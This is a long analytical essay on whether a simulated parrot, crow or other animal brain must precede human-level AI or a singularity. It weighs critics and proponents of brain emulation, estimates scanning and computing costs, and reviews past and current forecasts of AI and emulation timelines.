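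Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on a technical idea of a complex system. Describing such a system by averages over space and time loses information, and its next state depends on much more than its last step or two. Fluid turbulence is one of the simplest examples. They hold that nobody can write equations that predict a complex system well enough for engineering. Since the brain is a complex system and an emulation would have to predict it, they conclude that there can be no emulation, no human-level AI and no singularity.

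Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse "we don't know how" with "it can't be done". Mathematicians have proved that some things can't be done, such as writing a program that decides for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim this kind of impossibility but offer no such proof. They write repeatedly of "known" or "existing" mathematics, and they cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as authorities for thinking that no one could invent a new kind. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet people later invented it.

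He also notices that, on their account, a complex system is almost by definition one that nobody can model predictively. If so, calling the brain complex assumes what they set out to show. The complex-systems experts they cite take the opposite view, that such systems follow algorithms and people can understand them.

In one passage, Landgrebe and Smith do argue that approximations must fail, because an approximate model of a complex system diverges from reality exponentially. Rapaport takes this as a point about how much computation an exact model would require. It reads more naturally as a point about chaos, which also limits weather models. They can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, but they still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a machine with human-level intelligence would have to behave intelligently, but it wouldn't have to do what a particular person would have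 done.

Rapaport's other, related objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They write that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine to replace people in complex tasks, but people also make inexact predictions. A driverless car is useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a mathematical proof that it is safe. And since human intelligence covers a range, an AI only has to fall within that range and doesn't have to copy any particular person's brain.

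They claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, but that claim has held up poorly. Rapaport conceded in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Language models also base each word on thousands of earlier ones, so a system's long memory is not in itself an obstacle to modelling it.

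The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has raised a similar objection. He argues that no computer can reproduce the brain, because the brain's most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. The same replies apply to his argument. Unpredictability limits forecasts of what one brain will do, but it doesn't show that only brains can do intellectual work.

Neither objection supports a sceptic who wants to see a simulated crow brain before expecting a singularity. A crow's brain is also a complex system, with more than a billion neurons, so if Landgrebe, Smith and Nicolelis are right, nobody will ever emulate one. Their objections support "never" rather than "not until a crow's brain has been simulated".

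### AI built without copying a brain

Allen and Greaves had good reason in 2011 to call AI brittle. One of their examples was that a program could not infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. In an online discussion of the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a commenter agreed that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and guessed that by the time AI could make the tightrope inference, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off".

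Language models now make such inferences routinely. Developers built them without scanning a brain or first working out how people know that tightrope walkers have good balance. They don't understand the finished models in detail either, and Rapaport lists this opacity among the field's unsolved problems. So building software that can do this and much more, including some research mathematics, did not require a deep understanding of cognition.

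This does not refute the second premise. Nobody has yet built human-level AI by any method, and at OpenAI people still choose the research questions and have to intervene in many of the longer tasks. A sceptic can argue that direct methods will stall partway because the rest requires something that only brain research can supply. The missing piece might be the ability to keep learning from experience, which crows have but which Bostrom observes that current systems lack once they are in use.

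But a sceptic who names an ability that brains have and AI lacks must also explain why engineers can't produce it another way, and lists of such abilities have tended to shrink. In 2023 Rapaport wrote that language models only appeared to reason, revise their beliefs and make plans, among other things. He added that nobody had shown any of these to be beyond computation, and he expected progress from combining neural networks with older methods based on logic. By 2026 AI agents at OpenAI were completing some research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, which is hard to do without something that works like planning. The agents may still not understand what they are doing, but, as Chalmers argues, their outputs are what matter for a singularity.

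The premise could be weakened to say only that AI relies on some understanding of the brain. This is true of artificial neural networks, which borrow the idea of many simple connected units, but engineers borrowed that idea decades ago without simulating any animal.

The other is to say that language models do copy brains, since they learn from text that people wrote. Schons thinks they are brain simulators in a sense. If this counts as copying, though, developers imitated humans without imitating an animal first. The more loosely we define the copying that AI requires, the less reason there is to think that a smaller brain has to be copied before a human one.

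### Chalmers's argument from emulation

Someone might cite Chalmers in support of the sceptics, because one of his arguments for human-level AI relies on emulating the brain. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters such as a war or a ban, there will be human-level AI before long.

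Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that obey laws. For the second, he argues that physics allows people to simulate small-scale processes as closely as they like, so they could emulate any machine by simulating the processes inside it. The third follows because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

The second premise is the weakest. Even if the laws of physics permit a simulation, computers may not be powerful enough to run it, and people may not be able to collect the data needed to start it. Chalmers allows centuries for this, so he doesn't have to claim it will happen soon.

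Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that emulating a brain would be enough to produce human-level AI. The sceptics need to show that human-level AI is impossible without copying or understanding a brain. Chalmers rejects this, writing that his arguments don't settle how AI will first arrive. He lists artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as other possibilities, and doubts only direct programming, in which people write an intelligent program from scratch.

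Flight is the usual comparison. An exact copy of a bird would fly, but an aeroplane flies too. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The comparison shows that copying nature isn't always necessary, but not that there is an alternative for intelligence. Aircraft designers had a theory of lift and could test their wings in a wind tunnel, and AI developers have nothing as good. Chalmers's argument from evolution gives slightly more support for an alternative, since evolution produced human intelligence without another intelligent brain to copy.

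### Whether a smaller brain must come first

A team that set out to copy a human brain would have strong practical reasons to start with a smaller one. The Wellcome Trust report that Schons cites estimated that imaging a mouse's brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, and that mapping the full connectome could take up to 17 years. Images of a human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 times as much storage. If the work grows in proportion, imaging a human brain would take at least 200,000 microscope-years and cost $400 billion or more. No funder would pay for this before the method had worked on a mouse.

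Modellers also depend on animal studies to learn how the parts of a brain behave. Researchers can't alter the genes of healthy people to make their neurons glow, or dissect their brains afterwards. They would have to study animals first and then check how far the findings apply to the human brain.

So if emulation is the route, somebody will very likely emulate an animal first. The sceptic's premise is the stronger claim that somebody must. A team could test many of its methods on human brain tissue removed during surgery. That would leave some problems undiscovered until the end, such as those in how distant regions work together, but a rich or impatient team might accept the risk.

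The premise also leaves open how clever the smaller animal has to be. It would hold even if a complete fly were enough preparation and nobody had to simulate a parrot first. But a fly probably wouldn't be enough, given Mineault's warning that success with flies may not carry over to brains that depend more on learning. A careful team would want to succeed with at least one animal that learns a great deal, such as a mouse.

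The team might then be able to go straight from a mouse to a human. That is a large step, since a human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse's. But researchers who have finished the fly are already working on the mouse, which has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and Zanichelli and colleagues' report also goes straight from the mouse to the human. These examples show that some of the people who know the work best don't treat an intermediate animal as necessary, though this doesn't prove that skipping one is safe.

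The Fudan simulation is a warning against skipping animal brains. Its builders could go directly to a human-sized model because they weren't trying to reproduce the causes of one brain's activity. A team with that goal would have found out how wrong its guesses about the wiring were much more easily by simulating a mouse brain first.

Human-level AI might also come before a simulated animal brain, the reverse of the order the sceptics expect. Cannon said in 2011 that computers were already helping people to scan and model brains, and tools such as PATHFINDER now automate far more of this work. Better AI would make it cheaper to simulate a parrot, and AI that could do research might also work out how to record from the living brain, in which case human-level AI would have made the simulated parrot possible.

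### Whether the smaller brain must be a bird's

Simulating a grey parrot's brain would divide the very large step from a mouse brain to a human brain into two more manageable ones, because the parrot's neuron count lies between theirs.

An owl monkey would do the same. It has about as many neurons as a grey parrot, and it has the layered cortex that humans have and birds lack, so findings about its cells and circuits would be much more likely to hold for people. The parrot's advantage is its more compact brain. A monkey's brain with the same number of neurons would probably be around twice as heavy and take about twice as long to image, but that difference is minor in a project whose final stage is a brain thousands of times larger than a mouse's. Some teams might still choose the parrot because experiments on monkeys raise harder ethical questions, but simulating a parrot's brain first would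 not be necessary.

Evolution had to produce small brains before large ones, but that is weak support for the claim that an animal brain must be simulated first. The lineage that led to humans separated long ago from the one that led to parrots and crows, and each produced clever animals independently.

Birds are more valuable for understanding intelligence in general. Crows and parrots show complex cognition like that of primates, but they have neither a large brain nor a mammalian cortex. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, 2024) describes the view, common among neuroscientists who compare species, that such cognition requires both. Comparing these birds with monkeys could help separate the features intelligence needs from those mammals happen to have.

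However, if a raven can do about as well as a great ape in some tests even though its brain is arranged quite differently, then at least two arrangements can support that level of ability, and it becomes harder to believe that only the human arrangement can support human intelligence. This evidence is limited, because bird and mammal brains both consist of neurons and may share some circuits from their last common ancestor. But it still counts slightly against the claim that engineers have to copy a human brain, which is the claim the sceptic needs most.

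A sceptic could require that the brain of any clever animal be simulated first, such as a parrot, a crow or a monkey, rather than specifically a bird. This premise is much better, and the argument would then depend on whether copying or understanding a brain is the only way to human-level AI.

### The conditions and the routes

For a simulated parrot or crow to be a prerequisite, all of the following would have to be true:

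- Nothing less than human-level AI can set off a singularity, and neither can people with enhanced brains.
- Every attempt to build human-level AI directly will fail, so that developers have to copy a brain or understand one in detail.
- Tissue samples and simpler animals, including the mouse, are not enough preparation for a human brain.
- No other clever animal can take the place of a parrot or a crow.

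The chance that all four conditions hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Even if a sceptic gave each condition an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be only 41%. The chance of the last condition should be far lower than 80%, since an owl monkey seems at least as suitable.

The conditions also don't apply equally to every route. The sceptics' argument leaves out brain enhancement. Chalmers mentions genetic, surgical, educational and drug-based methods, as well as implants that replace or extend parts of the brain. Enhanced people might find further ways to enhance themselves, and so start an intelligence explosion without anybody copying a brain. Chalmers suspects this would be at best a first stage before non-biological systems took over, because living tissue is slow and the brain's design may limit what additions can achieve.

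| Route | Does it go through human-level AI? | Does it require copying or understanding a brain in detail? | Must someone simulate a smaller brain first? | Must it be a parrot or crow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI built directly | Yes, or something close to it | No, on present evidence | No | No |
| Human brain emulation | Yes, the emulation would be one | Yes | Very likely in practice | No, a mouse or monkey would do |
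| Enhanced human brains | Not at the start | Some understanding, but no copy | No, trials on living animals could be enough | No |

An animal brain would have to be simulated first only if people reach human-level AI by emulating a human brain. That route would become more important if people stopped making progress on building AI directly, or if governments banned the largest training runs but still allowed brain research. The sceptics would then have a fairly good argument for expecting a simulated mammal brain before a singularity.

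## What a simulated parrot or crow, or the lack of one, would tell us

A sceptic who gives up the claim that a bird's brain must be simulated before a singularity could still make the weaker claim that the simulation is a milestone, so that its arrival would show that a singularity was close and its absence would show that one is far off. These two inferences need separate treatment, because an event can be strong evidence for something even when its absence is only weak evidence against it. For example, a fire engine outside a house is a good sign of a fire, but a house without one outside may still be on fire, because the fire engine may not have arrived yet.

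### From a parrot to a person

Suppose a laboratory announced an emulation of a grey parrot that had passed every test of accuracy, both inside the brain and in behaviour. A human brain has about 55 times as many neurons, or fewer than six doublings. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a computer for the human brain would cost no more in twelve years than the parrot's computer costs now. That alone would not mean that an emulated person would arrive at about that time.

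This is too pessimistic about computing power. The team at Fudan University has already run 86 billion simplified neurons, though slowly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 online analysis, estimates that a fairly detailed human emulation could run in real time on 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. AI companies already own far more than that.

But the other steps don't speed up with the chips. The time needed to scan a brain depends on its volume, and a human brain has about 120 times the volume of a parrot's. Expansion microscopy might reduce the work to 16,000 microscope-years, less than a tenth of what electron microscopes would need, if researchers could combine it with faster optics that don't yet have the necessary resolution. Finishing in a year would then take 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers. Better computers would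 help process the images, but people or robots would still have to preserve, slice and stain the tissue.

Testing is slow too. Alex took years to learn his vocabulary, so it would take years to find out whether a living parrot and its emulation learn words in the same way. A person takes even longer to develop. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had failed to record an important molecule would have to start again with another brain.

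The best reason to expect a short gap is that whoever emulated the parrot would already have worked out how synapses change as an animal learns. According to the 2026 analysis, these rules are the critical uncertainty in the whole project, but finding them may be close to a one-time task because most differences between individuals lie in the wiring. If the same rules held for people, most of the remaining work would be scanning.

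However, the analysis also gives evidence that learning is sensitive to small chemical differences. Changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think, and a common class of sedatives impairs people's ability to form memories. Parrots and people differ by much more than one amino acid, so a human emulation that ran on a parrot's rules might talk sensibly for a few minutes and then fail to learn anything, or learn in a way that no healthy person does.

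Bostrom (2014) argued in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation requires very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. That favours a short gap, since a team that had emulated a parrot would mainly face engineering problems. But he also expected early human emulations to be crude and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He thought that even before then, the work would probably help developers build AI that borrows principles from the brain without copying it. Those developers would be very interested in a working model of an animal that keeps learning for decades, so a simulated parrot might bring a singularity closer without leading to an emulated person.

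Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* suggests an emulated insect as an earlier milestone. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, he thought it hard to judge how difficult emulation would be, but expected an emulated insect to make this much clearer. Progress on this route is therefore worth watching well before anyone simulates a parrot.

How much warning an animal emulation would give depends on which requirement is met last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation becomes possible once computers, brain scanners and neuroscience are all good enough. Computers came last in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computers come last, researchers emulate small animals while they wait for a machine that can run a human brain, which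 gives plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may be sudden, perhaps long after the public has dismissed the field.

These percentages depend heavily on Sandberg's guesses, as he acknowledges. When he used a different set of data on the history of computing, neuroscience was the last requirement to be met in 51% of scenarios and computers in only 32%. Evidence since 2014 also makes computers a less likely bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of biological data more fundamental. But a sudden human emulation would require detailed scans of a human brain to exist already when the last piece of neuroscience was worked out, and nobody is close to having them. While scanning is this expensive, small brains will probably be emulated first.

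The gap could shrink to months if a superintelligence did the work. According to the 2026 analysis, experiments on how neurons learn would take three to twelve months, scanning and checking a mouse would take two to four, and scanning a human would take another two to four, though the whole project could easily take more than a year. Because a superintelligence would already exist, the simulated animal would give no warning of one.

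### Whether emulated people would start an intelligence explosion

An emulated parrot would be a great scientific achievement, but it couldn't do a person's job, as an emulated engineer could. A participant in another session of the reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compared emulation to picking a lock, because a thief gets nothing until the lock opens. The economic effects of emulation could therefore arrive abruptly even if the technology improved smoothly.

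Copying and speed are the main reasons to expect an explosion. A company with one emulated researcher could run a thousand copies, or perhaps run one copy a thousand times as fast as a living person. Sandberg calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the technology first arrived, because he thought emulations would begin to compete with human workers at around that price. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars would buy at most one emulation, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers will already be much cheaper than they need to be. The number of emulations is then often below 1,000 but reaches billions in some scenarios, though he doubts that the extreme cases are plausible. So people might have little warning in the scenarios that could bring enormous numbers of emulations.

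Current chips would support far fewer emulations. The 2026 analysis's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. The analysis assumes that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million of these chips by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if all of it were used.

The simulations also could not run very fast. In the model, the program updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one update before starting the next. At five times real speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update, and the neuron calculations take about 11. At ten times real speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too little for those calculations even before the chips exchange any signals. Adding chips would leave each one with less to calculate but raise the cost, and at a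 hundred times real speed, a single message across the network would take up all the available time.

At five times real speed, 2,000 emulations would do as much thinking as 10,000 people, far short of the 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's computers alone. The estimates for emulations are rough, and the author made extensive use of Claude to produce them. But even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, emulating people would be a very inefficient way to use the world's chips for research. Better chips would reduce the number needed, as would training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, though nobody knows how much of a person's long-term behaviour such a network would preserve.

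For an explosion, the emulations would also have to lead to better ones. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's general formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall after the first human emulation, because researchers could edit software instead of scanning tissue and find new ways to organise teams of copies. He thought they would later run out of easy improvements.

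The obvious objection is that a copied brain is hard to improve, as Chalmers's doubts about emulation suggest. Small chemical changes can alter a person's memory and personality, so the changes needed to make someone much more intelligent could easily do damage. Unlike brain surgeons, researchers could experiment on a copy and return to the original if a change went wrong. But these experiments would raise serious ethical problems and take time. Even if the altered mind ran at five times normal speed, observing a year of its experience would take about ten weeks.

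Trial and error of this kind might produce somewhat cleverer emulations, but it doesn't look like a fast route to superintelligence. A more plausible intelligence explosion would begin with emulated researchers improving ordinary AI, but they would have to do a large share of that research to make much difference. Two thousand fast emulations might do that if they had no competition, but would add little if AI systems were already doing the work of millions of people.

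### What the absence of a simulated bird is worth as evidence

The other inference is that a singularity is unlikely because nobody has simulated a bird. Its strength depends on how likely emulation is to be the route to a singularity. In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 30% chance of a singularity within ten years, and assumes that if it were going to come through emulation, there would be an 80% chance that somebody had already emulated a clever animal.

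If emulation is 90% likely to be the route to a singularity, 27 points of the 30% chance of a singularity depend on emulation and 3 do not. The absence of an emulated animal cuts the 27 points to a fifth, or 5.4, which leaves 8.4 points in favour of a singularity. The 70 points against one do not change, so the new chance is 8.4/(8.4 + 70), or about 11%. If emulation is only 5% likely to be the route, the same method gives 28.8/(28.8 + 70), or about 29%.

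| Chance that emulation would be the route | New chance of a singularity, if an emulated animal would have been 80% likely by now | New chance, if it would have been 50% likely by now |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |

The calculation assumes that nobody would have emulated the animal for any other reason. If we allow a 10% chance that someone would have, the results in the 80% column change by less than one percentage point. The bottom row also hardly depends on the assumed visibility of the animal step. Even if an emulated animal would have been certain by now, the chance of a singularity would fall only to 28.9%.

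The 80% figure is reasonable if it covers any clever animal, because a team less than ten years from emulating a person would presumably have finished emulating a mouse or a monkey, or at least scanned one. The figure would be too high for a parrot or a crow, since the team could easily have skipped birds.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the first column. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked AI researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing more than one answer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence included whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers did. The survey is more than ten years old, and saying that an approach might contribute is a much weaker claim than saying it will succeed first. Since then, AI built directly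 has made far more progress than emulation, so the bottom row is the most realistic for the next ten years.

The beliefs in the top row are also hard to hold together. Someone who was 90% sure that a singularity would have to come through emulation, and who knew how far scanning had got, would have no reason to start with a 30% chance of one within ten years. Most people who give a 30% chance already know that nobody has simulated a parrot, so lowering the figure when a sceptic reminds them could count the same evidence twice.

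The lack of a simulated bird could still matter if progress in brain simulation usually accompanied progress in AI, but there is little sign that it does. The wiring map of a worm's nervous system came out in 1986, and the worm still hasn't been emulated. Since then, AI has beaten the best players at chess and Go and begun to produce research mathematics.

One explanation for the lack of a simulated parrot is that brain emulation gets little money. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks that even a direct model of a honeybee's brain may come after human-level AI, because nobody has much economic reason to build one. The 2026 analysis estimates that brain emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. With about ten thousand times as much funding, AI developers could reach human-level AI first even if emulating a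 bee were the easier problem. The lack of a simulated parrot would be better evidence that simulating one is hard if somebody had seriously tried.

### Matching an animal without copying its brain

Sceptics could accept all this and still object that AI can't do what a crow does. This separate objection is about abilities, and an AI could answer it without containing anything like a crow's brain. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test" for such abilities. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, which can be a robot or a virtual animal in a simulated world, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam,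 and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

The 27 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Jeff Hawkins, who doubted the intelligence explosion in 2008. They want developers to learn from the brains of worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, in that order. Their list has no birds, but a crow would fit easily, with tests of flying, nest-building and finding hidden food.

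Zador and colleagues take their reason for starting with animals from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He argued that it works only because it rests on much older and more powerful skills of perception and movement. Zador and colleagues infer that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that going from there to human intelligence would be a considerably smaller step. They also suggest that once an AI could reproduce the behaviour of one species, adapting it to others, including humans, might be straightforward.

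This is a better argument for the sceptics than the demand for a simulated brain. It explains why animals might come first, and it doesn't require anyone to scan one. It also gives a reason to worry about AI that learns mainly from text. Zador and colleagues complained that language models still struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense, and that a game-playing program could fail if someone changed a few pixels on the screen. (They were also asking for investment in their own field, which needs a problem that current methods can't solve.)

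But AI has not developed in the order that the argument predicts. Zador and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that computers could beat anyone at chess, but no effective robot could fetch the set from a shelf, lay out the pieces and play. Language models could hold surprisingly cogent conversations, while no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. Robots may have closed much of that gap since then, but AI still acquired some distinctively human skills before it could match a squirrel. Since 2022 it has also written mathematical papers and completed research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

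Moravec was therefore probably right that abstract thought is less difficult than it looks. He seems to have been wrong that it works only when built on an animal's skills, at least for the kinds of thinking that AI now does. Language models may rest instead on the enormous amount of text written by people, who do have bodies. That text may still be too weak a foundation for everything that human researchers do, and progress would then stall until AI had learned more of what animals know. Current systems still can't do a whole research programme without people, so the evidence doesn't rule this out.

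The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted in Willison (2023), was surprised that novelists who wrote about superintelligent machines had not realised what would almost surely come first. Machines would be, say, 0.01% intelligent, and millions of people could use them at almost no cost. A singularity without any weaker machines before it would indeed be very strange, but Knuth's remark doesn't imply that those machines would resemble animals. The cheap chatbots that millions of people now use fit his description much better than a mechanical crow would.

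An AI that lacked a crow's physical skills could still start an intelligence explosion by doing AI research, but it would have more trouble transforming the rest of the world. Until robots can repair power stations and run experiments on living tissue, the pace of that change will depend partly on people. So the lack of a robot that can match a crow is a reason to expect the wider effects of an intelligence explosion to arrive more slowly, but only a weak reason to doubt that one will begin.

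## Forecast dates for the singularity and for brain simulation

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for sixty years, and when brains will be simulated for about twenty, so some of the predicted dates have already passed. Few of these predictions are about a singularity itself. Most forecasters predict when AI will reach human level or automate some kind of work, and leave open how soon any faster progress would follow.

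### Predictions that have come due

In 1965, Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Moravec expected machines to match human intelligence by about 2010 and later moved the date to about 2040. Both 2000 and 2010 passed without such a machine. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His 2030 limit is still ahead, as are Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

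Four famous predictors are too few to show a pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a broader study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they make the forecast. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 fits, since it was 24 years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, but Good's forecast of 35 years does not. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check it. However, Armstrong and Sotala had limited data.

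AI companies now give much closer dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. We will soon be able to check these predictions if people agree on what "powerful" means.

The record of brain-simulation forecasts is shorter than that of singularity forecasts, but no better. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Blue Brain Project, promised in a 2009 lecture a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Later that year Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who had already claimed to have simulated a mouse brain in 2007, announced a simulation of a cat brain. Markram sent IBM's chief technology officer an angry letter.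 Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, so most of the wiring in Modha's models can't have come from a real animal.

How badly Markram's prediction failed depends on what he meant by a simulation. The team at Fudan University simulated the right number of neurons in 2024, five years late, but nobody is close to a simulation whose wiring matches a human brain's. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, notes that sceptics often point to Blue Brain, which began in 2005 and passed some of its goals to the European Union's Human Brain Project in 2013. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex had only about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

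Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has set an even tighter deadline. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. But the main American mapping programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon would have to map the rest much faster than anyone else, or guess most of the wiring. A simple model of a mouse brain needs only about 20 GPUs, so Eon could well announce a mouse-brain emulation by March 2028, which would renew the dispute over what counts as an emulation.

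### Comparing computers with brains

One of the oldest forecasting methods is to extend the trend in computing power until it reaches an estimate of the brain's. Suppose that a forecaster wants to know when a chip at today's price will be able to run a human brain in real time. Let C be the number of operations per second that the money buys now and R the number that the brain requires. If computing power per dollar doubles every d years, then

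waiting time = d × log₂(R/C)

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives C as 67 trillion for one Nvidia H100 chip doing this kind of calculation. Estimates of R vary enormously. Schons thinks a simple model neuron needs at least a million operations a second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁶ for 86 billion neurons. The 2026 analysis starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for more realistic neurons, then reduces this to as little as 3 × 10¹⁷ with more efficient methods, such as skipping idle synapses. A simulation that included the brain's proteins would need about 10³³, by Sandberg's figures. The table starts in 2026 and assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

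| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year when the price of one H100 is enough | Year when the price of 1,000 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2047 | 2027 |
| Neurons with five compartments, efficient methods | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2050 | 2030 |
| The same neurons, without those methods | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2061 | 2041 |
| Proteins | 10³³ | 2153 | 2133 |

A forecaster could defend any of the top three rows, whose dates differ by 14 years in each column. Spending a thousand times as much brings every date forward by about 20 years. If computing power doubled every three years instead of two, the 2061 in the third row would become 2079. A forecaster could therefore choose these inputs to produce almost any date this century.

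Even with the right inputs, the calculation would not give the date of an emulation, because it ignores memory and, above all, the shortage of biological data. Forecasters also use the comparison to predict human-level AI, on the theory that a machine with as much computing power as a brain could do what a brain does. In the best-known forecast of this kind, a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra used the brain's computing power as a reference point for how much AI would need, then projected when that much would be available. Sarma and colleagues give about 2050 as her median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

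This method uses the brain only to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs, so the forecast doesn't depend on progress in brain simulation. Its main weakness is the assumption that matching the brain's computing power leads to human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues object that nobody has demonstrated this. Engineers might find algorithms that need far less computing than the brain uses, or fail to find any that work even with far more. Algorithms also keep improving, so the amount of computing AI requires changes from year to year. Algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed, and spending on computing has also grown faster. Analyses that apply newer trends to similar models now give central dates around 2030.

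The brain's speed matters less to such a forecast while spending is rising quickly. The highest of the top three estimates in the table is about 160 times the lowest, a gap that takes almost 15 years to close if computing power doubles every two years. But the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth a year, the same gap closes in about three years. Companies can't keep increasing their spending this quickly forever, and once they stop, uncertainty about the brain's speed will again shift the forecast by a decade or more.

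### Where "50% by 2064" comes from

Sarma and colleagues also report a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. They credit this figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, but it comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, which used 100,000 random scenarios and took its levels of detail from the 2008 report. Language models drafted most of the review by Sarma and colleagues, and people then revised and checked it.

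Each scenario sets several quantities at random, including how much detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, and the future course of computing prices. Serious work on scanning begins within the following thirty years and typically takes about ten years to succeed. The time neuroscientists take to interpret the scans varies much more widely. Half of the successful scenarios produce an emulation between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% do so before 2040.

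The 2064 date leaves out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Including them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and the chance probably doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s.

Earlier versions of the paper used different computing data and gave a more optimistic median of 2059. However, 51% of their scenarios never reached emulation, so the overall chance never reached 50%. Sandberg warns against treating these percentages as serious estimates of whether emulation is possible.

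The blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon* criticizes the model for assuming that the cost of computing falls to an absolute floor, which it approaches by about 2040. Sandberg later conceded that the assumption was pessimistic and tried a version without a floor. But even his original version is imprecise about the long run. The top of its 90% range for the computing power that a dollar will buy in 2100 is more than 10³⁷ times the bottom.

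In his newer forecast, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and a few decades for a human. The two forecasts are not independent, because an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation with Schons.

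Neither Schons nor Sandberg gives a date for simulating a parrot's brain, but a crude estimate can be made from Schons's dates for the mouse and the human. On a logarithmic scale, a grey parrot's neuron count is about 44% of the way from a mouse's to a human's. If a mouse brain is simulated in 2035 and a human brain in 2048, a parrot brain would be simulated in about 2041. Using the latest dates Schons allows for both, the estimate is the late 2060s. The real date would probably be later still, because so little of the work on emulation concerns birds.

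### Extrapolating what AI can do

Another method extends the trend in AI performance, without considering the brain. Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasters use METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. If that rate continued, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. If a recent acceleration lasted, they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027.

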